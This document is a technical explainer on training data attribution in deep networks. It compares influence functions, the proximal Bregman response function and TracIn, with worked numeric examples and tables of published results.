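# Influence functions and training-path attribution in deep networks: what each estimates, what each costs and when they disagree

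## What does it mean to trace a prediction back to training data?

Training data attribution links a model's behaviour on one input to the examples the model learned from. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of training examples. The finished parameters contain no record of what each example contributed. An attribution method tries to reconstruct that record by scoring every training example for its contribution to a given prediction. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists uses including debugging, detecting mislabelled examples and choosing what goes into a dataset.

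Two families of methods compute such scores from gradients. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) distinguishes influence functions, which approximate the effect of retraining without an example, from training-dynamics methods, which follow the model through its intermediate states. TracIn is the best-known training-dynamics score. The two families share most of their vocabulary, which a small example can introduce.

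### A misread digit

Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits, which outputs a probability for each of the ten digits, is given a 7 with a very short top bar. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label 1 and only 0.2 to the label 7. This image is the query, the example whose prediction needs explaining. Two training images look like plausible causes. Image A is a correctly labelled 7 in similar handwriting, and image B is another 7 with a short top bar that was mislabelled as 1.

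The loss expresses the error as a single number. For classifiers it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so the query's loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A model that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30, and one that was certain of the 7 would have a loss of zero. In the notation used here, $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $z_i$ a training example, $q$ the query and $L(q,\theta)$ the query's loss.

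The gradient $\nabla L(q,\theta)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeats such moves. At step $t$ it takes one training example $z_t$ (in practice a small batch) and updates the parameters:

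$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the move. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals.

A gradient step on training image A lowers A's loss. It also changes the query's loss, because the model uses the same parameters for both images. The query's loss falls if its gradient points in a similar direction to A's, and rises if the two gradients point in opposite directions. Influence functions and training-path attribution both start from this effect.

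They differ in how they treat curvature. The gradient gives the local slope, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how that slope changes as the parameters change. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in the corresponding direction. Suppose a two-parameter model sits at the minimum of its training loss and the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. A move of 0.1 raises the training loss by 0.5 in the steep direction and by 0.005 in the flat one. Removing a training example whose gradient has equal components in both directions moves the minimum, to a first approximation, 100 times as far along the flat direction as along the steep one.

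When one training point is removed, the others offer what *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) calls "resistance". Influence functions account for this by multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian, a term that TracIn lacks. The inverse Hessian gives the most weight to the flattest directions, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) explains.

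### Two questions about image B

One thing a developer might want to know about image B is what would have happened without it. Koh and Liang start from this counterfactual question. The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining: train again on everything except the one example, and compare. In the form that Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use, the score is

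$$\mathrm{LOO}(z_i,q) = L(q,\theta_{-i}) - L(q,\theta)$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the final parameters of the model that never saw $z_i$. If the query's loss drops from 1.61 to 1.50 when training leaves out B, then B scores −0.11. If it rises to 1.95 without A, then A scores +0.34.

Scoring a whole training set like this takes one training run per example, plus the original, or 55,001 runs for the 55,000 digit images in Koh and Liang's experiments. The scores are also noisy, because training involves random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data can give noticeably different predictions for the same query, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one image. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of models needed to measure one example's effect to within an error of $\sigma$ grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error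 takes four times as many runs.

We would therefore like to predict the result of retraining without doing it, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives as the aim of "predictive data attribution". Influence functions are one such method. They work out how the query's loss responds to a very slight change in an example's weight in the training loss, then extrapolate to the effect of removing the example.

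A developer might also want to know what effect image B had in the training run that actually took place. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn, defines an ideal measure of this effect. It records the query's loss before and after every step and credits the change to the example used in that step. Here is such a record for an invented run with four training images and five steps.

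| Step | Image used | Query's loss before | Query's loss after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 2.30 | 2.20 | +0.10 |
| 2 | A | 2.20 | 1.75 | +0.45 |
| 3 | B | 1.75 | 2.00 | −0.25 |
| 4 | C | 2.00 | 1.80 | +0.20 |
| 5 | A | 1.80 | 1.61 | +0.19 |

The two steps on image A lower the query's loss by a total of 0.64. Training on C lowers it by 0.20 and on D by 0.10, while training on B raises it by 0.25. The net reduction is 0.69, exactly the fall in the query's loss from 2.30 to 1.61. The changes always add up to the total because each step begins where the last one ended, so the intermediate values cancel. Measuring them this way is impractical because it requires knowing the query before training starts. With batches, several images also share one step, and there is no obvious way to split the change between them. TracIn approximates each image's contribution with products of gradients,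 which makes both problems manageable.

B's ledger entry (−0.25) and its leave-one-out score (−0.11) are both correct, even though they differ. The ledger counts only the immediate effect of each step. But the step on B also changed the parameters from which steps 4 and 5 started, and leave-one-out retraining includes all the later effects of that change.

Leave-one-out scores and training-path attribution also disagree about duplicates. Suppose the training set contains two copies of an image. Removing one changes almost nothing because the other remains, so each copy gets a leave-one-out score near zero. Under training-path attribution, both copies get credit for the steps that used them. Garima and colleagues call the counterfactual question inferior for this reason. Their objection seems right when leave-one-out scores are used to measure credit, but it fails when they are used as forecasts,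 because a developer who deletes one of two copies will see almost no change.

Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish the two aims in their survey. In its comparison table, they mark influence functions as estimating the leave-one-out effect and leave that entry blank for TracIn. Mucsányi and colleagues find TracIn more intuitive than influence functions, but they think it is hard, perhaps impossible, to say which is conceptually better, and they leave the choice to empirical tests on the task at hand.

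### Which sign means "helpful"

From here on, a positive score means that the training example lowers the query's loss. Garima and colleagues call such an example a proponent of the query and one with a negative score an opponent. Image A is a proponent and image B is an opponent. Labels alone don't determine whether an example is a proponent or an opponent. Koh and Liang show a correctly labelled training image of a 7 that raises the loss on a test image of a 7, because the two are very different as inputs to the model.

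The original papers differ in their sign and scaling conventions. Koh and Liang's formula measures how the query's loss changes as an example gains weight, so helpful examples get negative scores. Mucsányi and colleagues flip that sign, as this report does. Papers also differ on whether to divide by the number of training examples, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives the influence function only "up to sign and dataset-size conventions". Dividing rescales every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of the examples, but flipping the sign reverses it.

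### The path runs through parameter space

TracIn is a path-based score. The path is the sequence of values the parameters take during training, from their random starting values $\theta_0$ through every update to the final values $\theta_T$. Each point on the path is a complete model. An older method uses the word "path" in a different sense.

In research on explaining neural networks, "path methods" more often means integrated gradients and its relatives. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to find which features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, account for a prediction. The method keeps the model fixed and varies the input. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the actual image, and adds up the gradients of the output with respect to each pixel along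 the way. For the misread 7, integrated gradients would highlight strokes in the query image, while TracIn would return a list of training images.

Integrated gradients and TracIn share an author, Mukund Sundararajan, and both draw on the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths. The theorem states that the difference between a function's values at two points equals the integral of its gradient along a path between them. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to prove that their pixel scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Garima and colleagues cite it as the inspiration for TracIn. The sum of the ledger above is the counterpart for training, with discrete steps in place of a continuous curve. Mucsányi and colleagues call TracIn the integrated gradients of training-sample attribution.

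The gradient at the endpoint can miss effects that a path captures, though it takes much less computation. In a one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. Its gradient at $x=2$ is zero, even though $x$ accounts for the entire rise. Something similar happens in training. Once a model fits its examples well, their gradients are tiny, and Garima and colleagues observe that checkpoints from after convergence add little to the score.

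The analogy is limited because the analyst chooses the path for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the method's remaining formal guarantees. TracIn instead uses the path that one training run actually took. A second run with another random seed would take a different path and could divide the credit differently.

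### Scoring the scores

Looking at the top-ranked images is a useful sanity check on an attribution method, but visual resemblance is a poor guide to influence. Leave-one-out retraining provides a ground truth, though it has the compute requirements and noise described above. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is based on removing many examples at once, so that the effects are large enough to see. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses the same definition.

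To compute the LDS for one query, we draw random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, say half. For each subset, we add up the method's scores for the examples inside. The sum is the method's prediction for a model trained only on that subset. We then train a model on each subset and record its output for the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the outputs. It compares only their order, so 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and values near 0 mean little or no relation. If the recorded output is the loss, we negate it, because under the convention used here a high sum of scores should go with a low loss.

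As a toy case, we can use the ledger's scores (A +0.64, B −0.25, C +0.20, D +0.10) and three subsets of two images each, with invented results for the retrained models.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Query's loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.84 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.39 | 2 | 2.10 | 3 |
| B, D | −0.15 | 3 | 1.90 | 2 |

The scores rank the best subset correctly but swap the other two. For $m$ subsets without ties, Spearman's formula is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The differences here are 0, 1 and 1, so the LDS is $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. With three subsets, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, which is far too coarse for real use. The reported figure is an average over many queries.

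Adding up scores to estimate a group's effect assumes that its members' effects are additive, which is not strictly true. Hammoudeh and Lowd report work in which summed influence scores underestimated the effect of removing a related group of examples but still ranked the groups well. Errors of this kind have little effect on a rank correlation.

The LDS is also a counterfactual test. The toy calculation took scores that divide credit within a single training run and graded them as predictions of what retraining would do, as researchers do whenever they report an LDS for TracIn. A low LDS means that the scores predict retraining poorly, but they may still have divided the credit correctly for the run that took place.

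Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable estimate. Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets and train 5 to 100 models on each with different random choices, averaging the outputs to remove the noise of individual runs. This requires 500 to 10,000 models for one experimental setting.

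## What does an influence function estimate in a deep network?

An influence function can accurately estimate the effect of removing a training example when the model has a single optimum. A deep network usually has many, and the adjustments that make the formula usable in that case also change what it estimates.

### Origins in statistics

Statisticians developed influence functions to measure how strongly an estimate depends on individual data points. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces them to a 1974 paper by Hampel in robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. Koh and Liang (2017) take their formula from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book on regression, and mention an earlier related method, the "infinitesimal jackknife", which Jaeckel described in an unpublished 1972 memorandum. The early applications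 were small. For example, one of Cook and Weisberg's had 24 examples and 10 parameters, so they could compute the answer exactly. Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the formula for much larger models using gradients and Hessian-vector products, without forming the inverse Hessian.

### Deriving the score

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples. We give one example $z$ a weight of $1+\epsilon$ in place of 1:

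$$J_\epsilon(\theta) = J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\epsilon = -1$ removes the example. Let $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise this loss. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that the left-hand side doesn't change as $\epsilon$ changes and its derivative is zero too. The first term changes only because the optimum moves, at a rate of $H\, d\theta^*/d\epsilon$. The second contributes $\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, plus a piece multiplied by $\epsilon$ that vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. Setting the sum to zero and solving gives the movement of the optimum:

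$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The implicit function theorem justifies this step because it guarantees that $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ exists and varies smoothly near $\epsilon = 0$ if $H$ is invertible.

The chain rule then carries the movement over to the query. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the rate of change of its loss, and multiplying by −1, the change in weight that removes the example, gives the forecast:

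$$\mathrm{IF}(z,q) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

This is an estimate of the leave-one-out score, with the same sign and scale.

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single parameter. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, and the loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 6$, and $H$ is 1. The gradient for the example 14 is 6 − 14 = −8, so the formula predicts that removing it will change $\theta$ by −8/5, from 6 to 4.4. The mean of the other four numbers is 4. A query of 3 has loss 4.5 and gradient 3, so the score is 3 × (−1.6) = −4.8, while the true change in loss is −4.0. The errors are large because one example makes up a fifth of the data. The predicted change in the mean is $(N-1)/N$ of the true change, so with 1,000 examples it would be off by 0.1%.

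Koh and Liang work the formula out for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels. If the labels $y$ are 1 and −1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\, y_q y\; \sigma(-y_q\theta^\top x_q)\; \sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\; x_q^\top H^{-1} x$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example, so an example that the model confidently classifies correctly has almost no influence. Koh and Liang tested this factor and the inverse Hessian by removing each from the score, using a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The score exaggerated the influence of many examples when they removed the factor. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the query's label scored as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative.

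The derivation also covers editing an example. Correcting the label on image B, the mislabelled 7, is equivalent to moving weight from the mislabelled version to the corrected one. The predicted change in the query's loss is B's score with the wrong label minus its score with the right label.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the optimum is unique. A strictly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, guarantees this. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data equally well, and the one that training finds depends on where it started. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that the formula can still hold without a unique optimum. If the Hessian at a local minimum is invertible, then for a small enough change in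 a training example's weight, the new loss has exactly one minimum nearby, and the usual formula gives the direction from the old minimum to the new one. But the paper points out that a network retrained from scratch might never reach that minimum.

The second assumption is convergence, since the derivation starts from a gradient of zero. Developers often stop training earlier, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang look at what happens if we reweight an example at such a point and then take a Newton step, a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If $g$ is the remaining gradient, the step is approximately

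$$-H^{-1}g - \frac{\epsilon}{N} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The first part is the progress that further training would make anyway, and it is the same whichever example we reweight. The influence function keeps only the second part.

The third assumption is that the loss has positive curvature in every direction. Applying the inverse Hessian means dividing by the curvature in each direction, so the result is undefined if any curvature is zero, and in a direction with negative curvature the Newton step moves towards a maximum of the loss. Schioppa and colleagues cite evidence that most of a network's Hessian eigenvalues cluster near zero. In their own experiments with a ResNet, an image classifier, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5.

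The loss must also have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which consists of two straight lines joined at a corner. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, and the influence function greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve only to compute the scores, the correlation between the scores and the effects measured by retraining rose to 0.95. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have the same kind of corner.

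### Damping

The usual fix for small or negative eigenvalues is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ and so adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The table shows how $\lambda = 0.001$ changes the factor by which the inverse multiplies a gradient.

| Curvature | Factor without damping | Factor with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0 | undefined | 1,000 |
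| −5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Damping barely affects the steep directions. In the flat ones, it caps the factor at $1/\lambda$, so they can no longer dominate the score. It barely changes the eigenvalue of −5. A damping constant above 5 would make that eigenvalue positive, but it would also outweigh the curvature in every flatter direction. The score would then be close to a rescaled version of Grad-Dot, the dot product of the two gradients.

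Suppose we add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ to the reweighted loss. Repeating the derivation then gives the damped formula, with $H + \lambda I$ in place of $H$. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of removing an example when the parameters are also penalized for moving away from their trained values $\theta^*$. In the example with five numbers, $\lambda = 1$ halves the predicted change in $\theta$, from −1.6 to −0.8.

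A difference in $\lambda$ can be mistaken for a difference between algorithms. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA, a stochastic method of approximating the inverse, gave more accurate results than the standard conjugate gradient method. Bae, Ng and colleagues traced this difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each method (*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*).

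Schioppa and colleagues recommend another fix, which holds the parameters constant in the flat directions and lets them change only in the most strongly curved ones. This also changes the problem, since the real optimum could move in any direction.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

To deal with negative curvature, most recent work replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. A network's loss is curved for two reasons. The loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. The Hessian contains a term for each:

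$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top H_{y,i} J_i}_{G} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_k}\nabla^2_\theta f_k(\theta,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of example $z_i$, $f_k$ is the network's $k$-th output, $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{y,i}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first term. It is the Hessian we would get if the outputs were linear in the parameters.

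A model with one parameter shows the difference. Let the output be $\theta^2$, the target 1 and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta^2-1)^2$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the Gauss-Newton value is $(2\theta)^2 = 1$. The dropped term is the error, −0.75, times the second derivative of the output, 2, which gives −1.5. The true curvature is −0.5, which we can't use because it is negative. At $\theta = 1$ the error is zero and both values are 4. In general, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian are close when the model fits its training data well.

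The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. It can still have zero eigenvalues, so it also needs damping. The resulting formula is standard even for very large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to language models.

### The proximal Bregman response function

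After these repairs, the score has a different matrix, an extra penalty and gradients from a point that may not be an optimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked what problem this formula does solve. (Bae also led the 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation.) Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. A response function gives the parameters that result from each choice of $\epsilon$. In this one, $\theta_T$ stands for the parameters at the end of training, converged or not:

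$$\theta_{\mathrm{PBRF}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta_T,x_i)\big) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_T\rVert^2$$

The first term replaces the training loss. It penalises any change in the network's outputs on the training set, whether or not the change would be an improvement. The measure of change is the Bregman divergence:

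$$D_i(y,y') = L_i(y) - L_i(y') - \nabla L_i(y')^\top(y-y')$$

The Bregman term takes the loss at the new outputs $y$ and subtracts the loss predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs $y'$. For squared error, it simplifies to half the squared distance between the new and old outputs, and the training label cancels out. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct label for a training image of a 7, ordinary training would push that probability towards 1, but the Bregman term is lowest when it stays at 0.6. Bae and colleagues describe this as training on a dataset whose labels are the model's own predictions.

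The second term changes the weight of $z$. With $\epsilon = -1$, it subtracts the loss on $z$, so the objective falls as that loss rises. The third term is a penalty that corresponds to damping. Together, the three terms describe a model that unlearns $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

When $\epsilon = 0$, the trained parameters minimise this objective exactly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the Bregman and damping terms can't be negative, and both are zero at $\theta_T$. The derivation no longer needs a converged model. The Bregman term also has zero slope with respect to the outputs at that point, which removes the part of the curvature that can be negative and leaves $G + \lambda I$. Repeating the derivation therefore gives

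$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_T)$$

Researchers were already using this formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the Gauss-Newton matrix isn't an approximation here, because the score is the exact influence for the PBRF objective.

### Splitting the gap to retraining

Bae and colleagues tested how far this objective is from retraining by changing one thing at a time. They trained a network, picked 20 random training examples, and computed six sets of parameters for removing each one.

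| Source of the parameters | Name for the distance from the row above |
|---|---|
| Retraining from the original starting point without the example | |
| Continuing from the trained model without the example | Warm-start gap |
| Continuing with the damping penalty added | Proximity gap |
| Continuing with the PBRF objective | Non-convergence gap |
| Continuing with a linearised network and a quadratic loss | Linearisation error |
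| Influence function with an approximate inverse | Solver error |

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because each separates two legitimate questions about removal. The last two are errors in answering the PBRF question. Linearisation error arises because the formula extends a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to −1, and solver error because computing the inverse exactly takes too much computation for a network.

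Each distance is the average difference between the two networks' outputs on the training set. The models ranged from logistic regression to a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST a set of clothing images and Penn Treebank a collection of text. An MLP is a fully connected network, an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and AlexNet and ResNet-20 are image classifiers.

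| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
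| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The rows are in different units, so the distances can be compared only within a row. In logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, all five distances round to zero. In the networks, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors. The errors' share of the total is largest in the transformer, at about 5%. The sum of the five distances is an upper limit on the difference between the score and retraining, because changes in opposite directions can partly cancel.

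Bae and colleagues also compared the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions with the measured changes. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the effects, followed by the rank-based Spearman correlation. All five networks were trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Influence scores compared with | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
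| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Continuing from the trained model | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The scores track the PBRF well and retraining hardly at all. The individual correlations with retraining don't mean much, because with 20 deletions a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can easily be chance. A second table in the paper gives −0.10 for the MLP, where this one gives −0.55. The ranking can also be less accurate than the Pearson correlations suggest. LeNet has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.52, probably because the score captured a few large effects and ordered the rest poorly.

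Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the results of retraining for a convolutional network. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they tested only the 100 examples with the highest predicted influence. They also continued training from the trained model rather than from scratch, which avoids the warm-start gap.

Influence estimates match the PBRF closely with either the true Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the MLPs on four datasets, Bae and colleagues found Pearson correlations with the PBRF of 0.85 to 0.98 using the true Hessian with damping, and 0.90 to 0.98 using the Gauss-Newton matrix.

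In further tests on the MNIST MLP, wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and longer training shrank the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, reduced all five distances. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, so it brings the score closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. This matters for the LDS, which tests scores on models that may be trained on only half the data.

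### Why an accurate score can miss the effect of retraining

Even in a model with two parameters, the influence score can differ completely from the effect of retraining. Suppose the model outputs $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and is trained with squared-error loss, starting from parameters (0, 0). Example U has input (1, 0), example V has input (0, 1), and both have target 1. Training on both gives the parameters (1, 1), which fit both examples perfectly. The query has the same input and target as V, so its loss is zero.

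If we remove V and retrain from (0, 0), nothing moves the second parameter, so training ends at (1, 0) and the query's loss is 0.5. If we instead continue from (1, 1) without V, the model already fits U, so the parameters stay where they are and the query's loss remains zero. The PBRF also stays at (1, 1). The influence function gives V a score of zero because the gradient of an example with no loss is zero. This score matches the PBRF exactly but misses the 0.5 increase in the query's loss from retraining, even though the model learned about the query only from V.

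In this model, (1, 1) is the only optimum as long as V has any weight. Other optima appear only when the weight reaches zero, and a derivative taken at full weight does not reveal them. Most deep networks have many optima even with the full dataset. Under cross-entropy, the loss on an example rarely reaches exactly zero, but the gradients of well-fitted examples can be tiny.

The non-convergence gap comes instead from the extra training done after an example is removed. Suppose training on U and V stops early, at (0.8, 0.8), and the query now has U's input and target. Its loss is 0.02. If we remove V and continue training, the first parameter rises to 1 and the query's loss falls to zero. Leave-one-out retraining would make V look slightly harmful, although V has no effect on this query and the extra training caused all of the improvement. The influence function correctly gives V a score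 of zero.

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in cases like this, and one of their experiments supports the claim. They continued training each MLP twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results, which cancels much of the effect of the extra training. Using this difference raised the Pearson correlation with the influence scores from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, so much of the mismatch with continued training came from how they had measured removal.

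The same defence doesn't work for the warm-start gap. A developer who wants to know how a new model would behave without certain data is asking about retraining from scratch, and the PBRF is no substitute for that. Even that question has no single answer, because training involves randomness. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, sets out to account for this randomness.

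Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions don't need a forecast of retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the images by self-influence, an example's score on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions were similarly effective. However, they compared these rankings only with checking images at random. Koh and Liang used a stronger baseline, ranking by training loss, and found that self-influence beat it at finding mislabelled emails in a spam dataset. But their model was a logistic regression, for which the original derivation holds.

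## What does a sum of gradient products along training estimate?

An influence function uses gradients from the end of training, when a well-fitted example has almost no gradient. TracIn instead adds up an example's effects at the steps that used it. Garima and colleagues start from an exact record of how the query's loss changed during one training run, then replace parts of it with quantities easier to compute. With each replacement, the scores track the change in loss less closely.

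### The exact version

Suppose training uses one example per step, and $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$. The idealised score adds up the falls in the query's loss over the steps that used example $z$:

$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

This is the ledger for the misread digit, written as a formula. Garima and colleagues prove that the scores of all $N$ training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss:

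$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z_i,q) = L(q,\theta_0)-L(q,\theta_T)$$

Every step used exactly one example, so summing over examples includes each step once, and the intermediate losses cancel as they did in the ledger. The proof works for any loss function and learning rate, and training doesn't have to converge.

The lemma guarantees that the scores add up to the total, but not that they divide it correctly among examples. They would still add up if we credited each step to the example used one step earlier. The causal argument for TracIn's rule is that the current example's gradient alone determines the step in plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Even so, the score leaves out how changing that step would affect later ones.

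### From loss changes to gradient products

The next move is to replace each change in loss with a straight-line estimate. For a small step,

$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx L(q,\theta_t)+\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Under SGD, the step $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ is $-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$. Substituting it and summing over the steps that used $z$ gives TracIn:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

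The total is now approximate, because each step's estimate ignores the curvature of the query's loss and so adds an error of order $\eta_t^2$.

The error is easy to see in the one-parameter model from the derivation of influence functions, where the loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$ and the gradient is $\theta-x$. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the query is 5. Training takes three steps, on the numbers 10, −4 and 5.5.

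| Example | $\theta$ before the step | Example's gradient | Query's gradient | TracIn credit | Actual fall in query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −5 | 5.00 | 4.500 |
| −4 | 1 | 5 | −4 | −2.00 | −2.125 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −4.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 |
| Total | | | | 5.25 | 4.500 |

Training ends at $\theta=1$. The query's loss falls by 4.5, from 12.5 to 8, while the credits add up to 5.25. In this model the error at each step is half the square of the change in $\theta$, so the three errors are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. They all have the same sign because the query's loss curves upwards, so a straight-line estimate overstates improvements and understates harm. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same three examples get a total credit of 0.568 and the loss falls by 0.561, so the error drops from about 17% of the fall to 1.3%.

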